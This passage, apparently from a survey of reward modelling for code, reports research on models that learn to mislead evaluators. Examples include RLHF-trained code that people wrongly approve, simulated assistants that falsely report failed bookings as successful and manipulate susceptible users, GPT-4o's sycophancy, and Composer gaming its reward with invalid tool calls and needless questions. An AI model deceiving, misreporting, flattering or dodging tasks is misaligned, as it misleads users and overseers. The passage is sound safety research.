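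Chen, Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They call a verdict spuriously correct if it names the right winner but the stated reasons don't match a reference list of reasons. They tested several versions of their reward model on pairs from HelpSteer3, the family of datasets to which Wang and colleagues' comparisons belong:

| Training | Correct verdicts | Reference reasons found | Spuriously correct |
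|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then rewarded for the verdict alone | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then rewarded for verdict and reasons (RightDiff) | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding the verdict alone improved accuracy by 0.6 points but doubled the share of spuriously correct verdicts, an increase that accuracy alone does not show.

RightDiff multiplies two quantities to get its training reward. One is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The other is how closely the stated differences and criteria match the reference list. If there are four reference reasons and the model finds three, it earns 0.75 for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. When the researchers added the two quantities instead, the model could earn credit for plausible reasons even when it picked the wrong winner, and 9.8% of its verdicts were spuriously correct.

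The reward also has to stop the model from inflating its score. Each statement can match only one reference reason, so a vague remark can't count several times. Statements beyond the number of reference reasons don't count. Without that limit, the model listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

In the companion paper by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, a second model sees both responses and a single criterion, but not the reward model's final verdict, and decides which response is better by that criterion. Training rewards the reward model when its own judgement on that criterion agrees, which discourages it from rating the response it prefers overall as better on every criterion. Rewarding only the final verdict again raised overall accuracy, from 72.75% to 74.93%, but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.62% to 54.28%. The full method, which also guides the choice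 of criteria, raised overall accuracy to 76.68% and accuracy on individual criteria to 65.75%.

Both methods check a reward model's written reasons, which may not be what determined its verdict. Their advantage on code is also unclear. On the code part of RM-Bench, the larger RightDiff model scored 63.2% and the companion model 64.2%, compared with 66.6% for RubricARROW, another reward model of the same size.

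A more basic weakness of the reference reasons is that a large language model wrote them for the training data, and the researchers kept only the evaluations whose winner matched the existing preference label. If most raters had chosen the injectable function, this filter would have discarded an evaluation that correctly objected to the pasted-in user name and kept one that praised the comments.

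## Does training for approval make wrong code harder to catch?

If raters mark down only the mistakes they notice, training should remove those mistakes first and leave the ones they miss. The code could then contain as many errors as before, but people who check it would find fewer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge programs that a model wrote before and after training.

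### The programming experiment

The researchers fine-tuned a DeepSeek code model with 7 billion parameters on reference solutions from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems. Each problem comes with about 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. They then trained the model with PPO on 2,165 problems, using a reward that imitates a quick human check.

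Ten college students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had hired twenty people and dropped those who cheated or tested carelessly in a practice round. For each judgment, a student saw one problem and one program and had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, without knowing which version of the model had written it. Students could write their own tests and run the program, which the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines don't call for. They rated their confidence that the program was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A correct verdict with full confidence paid $9, and a wrong verdict with the same confidence paid $1.

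Across 250 problems, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after PPO, while correctness barely changed. The students also made more mistakes. The table includes a question-answering task from the same study. In that task, people read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long text, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

| Task | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
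|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Wen and colleagues measured the false positive rate only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of problems can't explain the rise.

The programming figures also show which kind of mistake increased. An evaluator can err by approving a wrong program, which raises approval, or by rejecting a right one, which lowers it. If correctness stayed exactly the same, errors could rise by 14.4 points and approval by 14.3 only if wrongly approved programs made up nearly the whole increase in errors. The students' new mistakes were therefore systematic, with almost all of them favouring the model.

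The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs, and a statistical test across students gave p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. That test accounts for differences between students but not between training runs, and a second run might have produced a model that behaves differently.

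### Why the wrong programs were harder to judge

The students' notes and tests suggest why wrong code became harder to catch. A wrong program from the starting model typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after PPO, a wrong program could pass all of the student's three to five tests. In one case, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but rejected the starting model's, which passed 58.3%.

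The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Students found them hard to follow and had to rely on tests, which these programs often passed. Many students looked first for lines that might crash on an unusual input, and these programs had fewer of them.

A rise in false positives like the measured one could occur without the model trying to deceive anyone, if training only made its errors less obvious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators approve 70% of the wrong programs that pass a few simple tests and 10% of those that don't. If a third of the wrong programs pass the tests, the false positive rate is 30%. If training raises that share to 63%, the rate rises to about 48%, even though the evaluators behave exactly as before.

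Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write faulty code when a trigger appeared. The probe did little better than guessing on the PPO-trained model. This may be because a model can write a wrong program without anything in its internal activity marking the program as wrong.

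### A reward without raters

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model, so they imitated how people checked programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. The easiest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model passed.

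This reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as different students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Full correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so two easy tests predicted a student's verdict better than full correctness did.

Still, the programming experiment used no preference pairs or learned reward. The students judged the models only after training, so their verdicts didn't affect it. They also saw one program at a time, whereas a rater who compares two programs has an extra clue. If the programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is usually wrong.

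The choice of reward matters most for readability. Code that passes two tests earns the same reward whether it is tidy or tangled, so nothing stopped the model from writing tangled code. Raters who follow guidelines about comments and coding style would penalise tangled code. Training on their choices might also make errors harder to catch, but probably by making wrong programs look cleaner.

A control run helps separate the effect of the reward from that of PPO. Wen and colleagues trained the starting model again, this time rewarding a program only if it passed all the tests, and had students judge the results on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the two-test reward. The students also became more confident and better calibrated when judging programs. This suggests that the weak reward, more than reinforcement learning itself,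 made wrong programs harder to catch.

### The critique and the reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found what they consider major bugs. The worst affect the question-answering task. Its texts average about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to a few hundred before passing them to the policy. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o classified the shortened text as insufficient to determine the right answer.

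The reward models saw none of the text. If a policy can't work out the answer and the reward model can't check it, the policy can do little to raise its score except argue more convincingly. When the critics ran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. With the original settings, the learned reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They next gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

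It isn't clear how much each change contributed. When the critics cut the texts again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Access to the text clearly helped the policy learn the right answers, but something else had removed that pattern. The critics also looked for a fall in accuracy, but Wen and colleagues' claim would hold even if accuracy stayed flat while approval rose. Nobody showed the new answers to human evaluators, so we don't know whether people would have found the remaining wrong answers more convincing.

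For programming, the critics found smaller problems. The training program limited both the problem statement and the model's answer to 384 tokens. Roughly 30% of the statements were longer than that (the critics' summary gives 35%), so the policy received them without their endings. The limit on answers may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder to read. But the critics did not repeat the PPO training or the human study for code, and they doubted that these limits explained most of the effect.

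The original researchers replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They wanted to imitate human judges who have no time to read a long text or write many tests, and they had not asked for deception in either the prompts or the rewards. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accepted that what counts as unintended is debatable.

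The reply works better for code than for question answering. A hurried judge may well skip most of a long text, but that doesn't justify withholding the text from the policy. The critics point out that the original paper never mentions withholding it. The paper does openly describe the two-test reward for code and explain the choice.

### What is left for code

The programming experiment seems to have no published replication, so its main result rests on ten students and, as far as the paper shows, one trained model.

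A rough calculation supports the critics' doubt that truncation explains most of the rise. Suppose 30% of the problems counted in the false positive rate had truncated statements, and only programs for those problems became more misleading. The rate for those problems would have had to rise by 61 points, from about 30% to 91%, to produce the overall rise of 18.3 points. If the share were half, because a model more often fails a problem it can't fully read, the rate would have had to rise by 37 points. Truncation could have had a wider effect if the policy learned a habit from the truncated problems and applied it to all the others.

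If the control run used the same length limits, truncation alone can't explain why the false positive rate rose so much more with the two-test reward. The paper doesn't give the limits for either run, so this argument is plausible but not conclusive.

There is fair evidence that rewarding a model for passing quick checks can lead it to write wrong programs that people approve more often. The 18.3-point figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect in other models, because truncation may have inflated it and it comes from a 7-billion-parameter model solving short puzzles.

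The evidence about preference pairs is weaker still. Only one of the study's reward models learned from pairwise choices: the general one for question answering, which was trained on people's votes between chatbot answers. Accuracy rose in that version once the critics had changed the setup. The result for code carries over to preference training only if a reward model trained on comparisons ends up rewarding the same things as a few easy tests. This could happen if raters run the code briefly, but the study did not test it.

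### Feedback from users

The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They consider feedback from users importantly different from feedback from paid annotators, and say user feedback has already caused this problem in real products. Annotators follow written guidelines to compare answers to someone else's request, while users typically react to a single answer to their own request, often with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and may have hoped for a particular answer.

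Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied this kind of training in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the reactions of users simulated by another language model. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs. After each round, they had the updated model talk to the simulated users again and trained it on the new reactions.

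One of their four settings closely resembles a coding agent. A user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, it learned to:

- say that the booking had succeeded;
- question whether the user should make the trip at all;
- carry on as if it had not tried to book, for example by asking for more details.

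This is much like the hidden CUDA failure, except that here a language model learned the behaviour from feedback. A coding assistant has the same incentive if it can tell a user who won't read the log that the tests pass.

In another setting, users described personal problems to the chatbot, and only some of them, the susceptible users, rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to encourage such behaviour in those users and behaved properly with the rest, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. It could distinguish the two groups because the conversations contained hints about each user's character.

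In code, this weakens the protection that experts' choices give other users. Suppose 90% of users are experts who choose the safe database function 95% of the time, and 10% are novices who choose the tidy but injectable one 80% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, the safe function gets 87.5% of all choices, and with β = 0.5 and equal starting odds the optimal policy favours it by 49 to 1. If novices phrase their requests in a recognisable way, the optimal policy for those requests favours the injectable function by 16 to 1, and the experts' choices no longer protect the novices.

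Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

These experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and simulated users who would reward it. They did not study programming. However, their booking result depends on users reacting badly to an error message and being unable to react to one they never see, which seems a safe assumption.

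### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a real product is OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it on 28 April, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

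OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares a new version given to a small share of users with the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

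The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If training makes a model better at winning approval but no more accurate, a test that measures approval will show an improvement. A company has the same problem if it trains a coding assistant on accepted suggestions and then judges the new model by its acceptance rate.

OpenAI's explanation is valuable because it comes from people who could see the training data and reward signals. But the company called it an early assessment and had changed several things at once. The post doesn't report a test with the thumbs signal removed, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback. It also concerns general conversation, where users have fewer ways to find out that an answer is wrong than they do with code.

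### Training on accepts, rejects and edits

Users of coding products give feedback as they work when they accept or ignore a suggestion, and later when they keep, change or delete the code they accepted. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how the code editor Cursor uses such reactions to train Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit.

In the simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

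0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. (The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further ones.) Cursor releases an updated model, collects users' reactions and trains on them, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if both versions faced similar work, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. This helps users, since unwanted suggestions are distracting. But the improvement is mostly in when the model makes suggestions, and it doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

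Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, but both measures capture more than whether the user initially accepted an edit.

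Training also produced two kinds of unwanted behaviour:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded examples with an invalid call, so they never earned a negative reward. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the model learned to write invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.
- **Needless questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits that the model made. A clarifying question avoided the penalty for a bad edit, so the model began to ask questions when an edit was risky. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

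Both come from the feature that made Tab better. Doing nothing earns 0, which is better than a likely penalty. Holding back is useful in an autocomplete model, but an agent that holds back is avoiding the fix its user asked for.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch in live use because users who want to finish their work notice when a model fails them, so each attempt works like a bug report. This is convincing for failures that frustrate users or change a number the company monitors, as both of these did. It is less convincing for flaws that leave users satisfied, because those users have no reason to complain.

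GitHub had a similar experience with Copilot, its coding assistant. It says in *The road to better completions* that it first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began to also consider how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning instead produced long suggestions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

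GitHub reports that its newer model raised the number of accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Before release, GitHub also runs the model's suggested code against tests, has another language model score the code, and asks developers to try the model in their own work.

### What a user can notice when accepting

No study seems to have measured directly which flaws users notice at the moment they accept a suggestion. The signals that Cursor and GitHub describe, together with the evidence on code reviewers, suggest a rough division:

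| When the flaw is likely to show | Examples | What the product can record |
|---|---|---|
| Before accepting | A misspelled variable that the editor underlines, repeated lines, code unrelated to the task | A rejection |
| When the user runs the code | A missing import, a crash on ordinary input, a failed test | An edit, a deletion or a complaint |
| Much later, or never | SQL injection, a missing range check, code that is slow on large amounts of data | Usually nothing |

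In the middle row, users have an advantage over raters who only read code. A user runs the program in a real project with real data, and has a reason to care whether it works. Data on whether users keep the code can therefore teach a model to avoid mistakes that those raters would miss.

Rejections from the few users who spot a hidden flaw do little to discourage it. Suppose users accept 60% of suggestions like a database function that is vulnerable to injection. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the average reward for these suggestions is 0.35. If one in fifty of the users who would have accepted the function spots the flaw and rejects it, acceptance falls to 58.8% and the average reward to 0.338. Adding a helpful-looking comment that raises acceptance by two percentage points would more than offset that drop.

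Edits can even count against the safer code. A user who accepts Response B will probably rename `c` and `u`, which reduces the number of retained characters. Response A needs no renaming and works for ordinary names, so it may stay unedited until someone attacks the website. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If Cursor updated the model every five hours, it would make about 144 updates before an attack a month later revealed the flaw.

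## Can a model learn better judgement than its raters have?

A reward model may be able to judge code better than the people whose choices it learned from. If neither raters nor users notice an injection vulnerability, their feedback contains no objection to it. But a reward model usually starts out as a language model already trained on a lot of code, and probably on many warnings about SQL injection. On the security pairs in CodePrefBench, several language models were far more accurate than the developers.

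### How flawed labels could teach the right concept

If pretraining has already produced a pattern of internal activity that separates secure code from insecure code, the model doesn't have to learn the difference from the labels. Training only has to connect that pattern to the score, and labels with many mistakes might be enough for that.

It depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs, each with one safe and one injectable function, and the tidier function is the safe one in 70 of them. Careless experts always recognise the flaw but record 30% of their answers backwards, at random. Novices never see the flaw and always choose the tidier function. Both groups pick the safe function 70% of the time, but their labels fit different rules:

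| Rule the reward model could learn | Share of experts' labels it predicts | Share of novices' labels it predicts | How often it picks the safe function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer secure code | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Prefer tidy code | 58% | 100% | 70% |

Security explains the experts' labels better than tidiness does. Given enough pairs, a reward model that learns to judge by security can be right every time, even though its raters were right only 70% of the time. A reward model trained on the novices' labels learns to favour tidiness instead, and is no more accurate than the novices.

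Random errors therefore don't strictly limit what a model can learn. Systematic errors are harder to overcome because the model can learn to predict them. A rule that predicts raters' choices always fits their labels at least as well as one that identifies secure code. A model trained on human writing has also had plenty of opportunity to learn what programmers find readable.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

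Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a model can outperform its supervisor. The researchers, at OpenAI, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model, so that they could still check everything against the correct answers. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
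2. Train a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score from step 3. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

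The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins:

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer is right | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
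| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting choices between ChatGPT responses | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

The last task, reward modelling, matters most for preference training. Burns and colleagues list the reason for its poor result as an open question. Even a PGR of 1 would not have shown that a model had surpassed human raters, because the "correct answers" were human raters' choices and the ceiling was a reward model trained directly on those choices.

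They also tested whether the kind of error matters. On a set of science questions, they compared two kinds of labels with the same accuracy. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, but improved very little when they came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features, which made the mistakes easy to reproduce. On several other tasks, they put all the mistakes on the longest prompts, and students picked up these errors much faster than those of an ordinary weak model. In the most extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's verdict into the prompt, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

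Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But the supervisors were small language models, and pretraining had not prepared the students to imitate them. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may find human errors much easier to imitate. Raters' fondness for tidy code is probably one of the easier errors for a model to pick up.

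They also tried a training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. This loss helps only if the student's own answers are good, and their version relied on knowing roughly how many answers of each kind to expect.

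More hopefully, a reward model might learn to recognize subtle flaws in code from raters who catch the obvious ones. Burns and colleagues tested something similar by training chess models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. The models improved on average, but did no better on hard puzzles than before training.

### Later work, including code

Theoretical papers have since examined how labels with systematic errors limit a student. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) separates the student's error due to noisy labels from its error due to spurious correlations, meaning features that go along with the right answer in only some data. In the simplified setting of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on biased labels does not converge on the true answer, however much data it gets. *The Mechanism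 of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a more hopeful case, in which a reward model, represented by a two-layer network, uses its prior knowledge to learn from a weaker one. All three papers study mathematical models far simpler than a language model that reads code.

The most relevant experiment on code is in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. One task was to judge whether a solution to a programming problem was correct. The training problems were easy to medium, and the test included harder ones. On this task and two others, judging mathematics and predicting chat preferences, most existing methods reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of only about 0.2.

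The researchers then had nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, search for better methods on the chat task. After five days and about $18,000, the best method reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method tuned by two human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method reached 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code, which was still double the human-tuned result for code. Another method that had worked on chat and mathematics worsened the results on code, because it relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker for code.

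A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 ran into a similar problem. The method estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, weighed the label against the student's judgement and retrained the student on the corrected labels. Accuracy on a dataset of chat preferences rose by 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the model's initial preferences between responses, which were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences, such as letting the model reason first, might have helped.

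So a model can learn to judge code better than its supervisor does, at least when the supervisor is a small model. None of these experiments used human judgements of code security, and a small model's mistakes may be quite different from those of a programmer who favours commented code.

### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, and people can make mistakes in both. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested what happens when the example responses (demonstrations) and the comparisons are both unreliable.

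Their coding task was BIRD, in which a model writes an SQL query to answer a question about a database. They trained a small model, with 2 billion parameters, on correct queries for half of the training questions, then used it to write demonstrations for the other half, many of which were wrong. They also trained a version of the small model to compare two answers, using pairs of a correct answer and a poorer one from an earlier stage of the small model's training. The student had 70 billion parameters. They counted the student's answer to a test question as correct only if its query returned the right result.

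Supervised fine-tuning made the student more accurate than the demonstrations it had learned from, though still far less accurate than a copy trained on correct demonstrations. The next stage used DPO to try to close some of the remaining gap. In each round, the student wrote new answers, the small model compared them, and DPO trained the student on the 15% of comparisons in which the small model was most confident. The student's accuracy barely improved, and in some cases it fell.

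Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the KL penalty. With a low β, the student overoptimised against the faulty comparisons, while a high β kept it too close to its starting point to unlearn the mistakes from the demonstrations. When they replaced the small model's comparisons with perfect ones on a mathematics task, DPO did improve the student, and low values of β worked best.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations instead of training the student on the comparisons directly:

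1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the questions from the half it has not seen. (On questions it had trained on, it would tend to repeat the mistakes in the demonstrations.)
3. Ask the rater, here the small model, to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident verdicts.
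5. Train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the updated demonstrations, and repeat.

Each round starts from the pretrained model, so the student doesn't inherit errors from the previous round's training. Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't exaggerate a majority the way a low β does. If 80% of the demonstrations for some kind of request are injectable, a model that imitates them will write injectable code about 80% of the time, compared with 94% for the optimal RLHF policy at β = 0.5.

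On BIRD, iterative label refinement consistently beat DPO over six rounds. The paper shows these results only as a chart, with accuracies between roughly 36% and 44%, so the advantage was at most a few percentage points. For one of the mathematics tasks, in which a model with 2 billion parameters supervised one with 7 billion, it gives exact figures:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
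|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| cDPO, a variant designed for randomly flipped labels | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

cDPO held up best of the three noise-resistant variants they tried, but it still lost accuracy. Ye and colleagues suggest that the mistakes in their data were systematic, while such methods assume random ones.

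Iterative label refinement still depends on the rater's judgement. Suppose that for every 100 demonstrations, the new answer would fix a mistake in 20 cases and introduce one in 10. A rater who picks the better answer 60% of the time accepts 12 fixes and 4 new mistakes, so the dataset gains 8 correct answers. If raters pick the better answer only 20% of the time, as they did with the safe function in the SQL example, the dataset gets 4 fixes and 8 new mistakes. Favouring confident verdicts might not help either, since the developers in CodePrefBench often felt very confident about security without seeing the difference between the answers.

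Ye and colleagues also ran a study with people, on general instructions rather than code. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained the machine-learning term "random forest" as an unmapped forest in nature, and another later replaced this with a model's correct explanation. Iterative label refinement again beat DPO over two rounds. But the results looked most like the simulations with poor demonstrations and good comparisons, so the workers were probably decent judges even in a hurry. The study therefore doesn't show that the method works when raters can't see the flaw. The researchers also didn't compare it with PPO and a separate reward model.

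### Has the reward model learned "secure" or "tidy"?

High accuracy isn't enough to tell which rule a reward model has learned. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' coding task, the AI agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right, which let them predict correctness without judging the code.

To find out what a reward model has learned, researchers need pairs in which security and tidiness point in different directions, and pairs in which only one of them changes. Three of the required functions have already appeared: Response A is tidy and injectable, B is cramped and safe, and C is tidy and safe. The missing one, Response E, is cramped and injectable:

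```python
def get_user(c, u):
    return c.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '{u}'").fetchone()
```

Each possible lesson predicts a different set of preferences:

| Comparison | Rewards only security | Rewards only tidiness | Rewards both, but tidiness more |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or A (both tidy) | C | No preference | C |
| B or E (both cramped) | B | No preference | B |
| C or B (both safe) | No preference | C | C |
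| B or A (in conflict) | B | A | A |

Comparing B with A is the most important test, but it is not enough by itself. A reward model that prefers A might have failed to detect the vulnerability, or it might have detected it but given more weight to the comments. Comparing C with A shows which explanation is correct. That comparison would also be misleading alone, because a reward model could pass it every time and still prefer tidy, injectable code to cramped, safe code.

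Real scores are never exactly equal, so the test needs many functions. With 200 sets of four, a reward model that ignores security would choose C over A about 100 times, and rarely fewer than 86 or more than 114. The sets should also vary how the flaw looks. If every unsafe query used Python's f-strings, as A and E do, a reward model could pass just by giving f-strings lower scores. Some unsafe versions should therefore join strings with a plus sign, and some safe ones should use f-strings, for instance to insert a fixed table name.

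A reward model that passes the test might still have learned only the flaws that raters notice. The test can show that the model has gone beyond its raters only if it includes flaws they usually miss, such as the missing range check that most of Braz and colleagues' reviewers overlooked. If a reward model trained on such reviewers' choices consistently scores the version with the check higher, even when the other version is tidier, it has learned something that most of those choices did not reflect.

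If a model trained on raters' labels fails to learn to prefer secure code, researchers could investigate why by training a second copy, as a control, on labels with the same number of mistakes placed at random. If the second copy learns to prefer secure code, the pretrained model had the necessary knowledge and the raters' systematic errors steered training away from it. If both copies fail, the model may lack the knowledge, or the knowledge may be too hard to draw out with labels that contain that many mistakes. No published study seems to have run this test on code security.

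Developers can probe a failed reward model's internal activity to check whether the model still represents security. On a set of language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on correct answers averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% after the models had trained on weak labels. The second figure is close to the 82% reached by training the whole model on correct answers. Training on flawed labels had made the right concept easier to find, even though the models' own answers were less accurate than the probe's. Developers could use such a probe to correct a reward model's scores, but to train the probe for security they would need labels from someone or something that can detect the flaw.

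## How can raters be helped to judge code better?

The most direct way to get labels that reflect a hidden flaw is to help raters notice it. Developers can let raters run the code, show them a list of suspected bugs, choose raters who know the subject, or change the questions on the form. These methods address different causes of bad labels, so developers first have to find out why their raters misjudge code.

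### Running the code

Raters who only read a program have to work out in their heads what it will do. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where raters can watch it run instead. A user types a request and two unnamed models answer. The site runs both programs in isolated environments and shows the results, such as web pages, games or text, side by side. Users can try out the programs, edit the code and run it again before they vote for one answer, a tie or "both bad". The site shows nothing until both programs have finished, so a fast model gains no advantage.

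One user asked for a gallery website. Both answers looked reasonable as source code, but only one produced a good picture grid when it ran.

Over five months from February 2025, the site collected 14,123 conversations with ten models. Zhuo and colleagues kept only the votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and whose code had run, which left 4,731 votes.

That filter means the dataset has no votes from people who only read the code, and the study didn't compare raters with and without execution on pairs with a known answer. Its measured gain concerns AI judges. The researchers turned the votes into a benchmark, BigCodeReward, in which a judge has to predict whether people preferred the first answer, the second or neither. Each judge did this once from the code alone and once with the output or screenshots as well. These are six of the fifteen judges:

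| AI judge | Agreement with votes, code only | Agreement with votes, code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen judges agreed with people more often when they had the results, but the two InternVL3 models agreed less often. Those two improved on problem-solving tasks, where programs mostly print text, and got worse on everything else, so the screenshots may have caused the drop.

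The higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. The people who voted had seen the programs run, so a judge that sees the same results should predict their votes better, even where the votes are wrong. Zhuo and colleagues do cite older studies in which people often misjudged whether code was correct without running it. But running code does not guarantee a correct judgment, since the students in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment could run every program and still approved many wrong ones.

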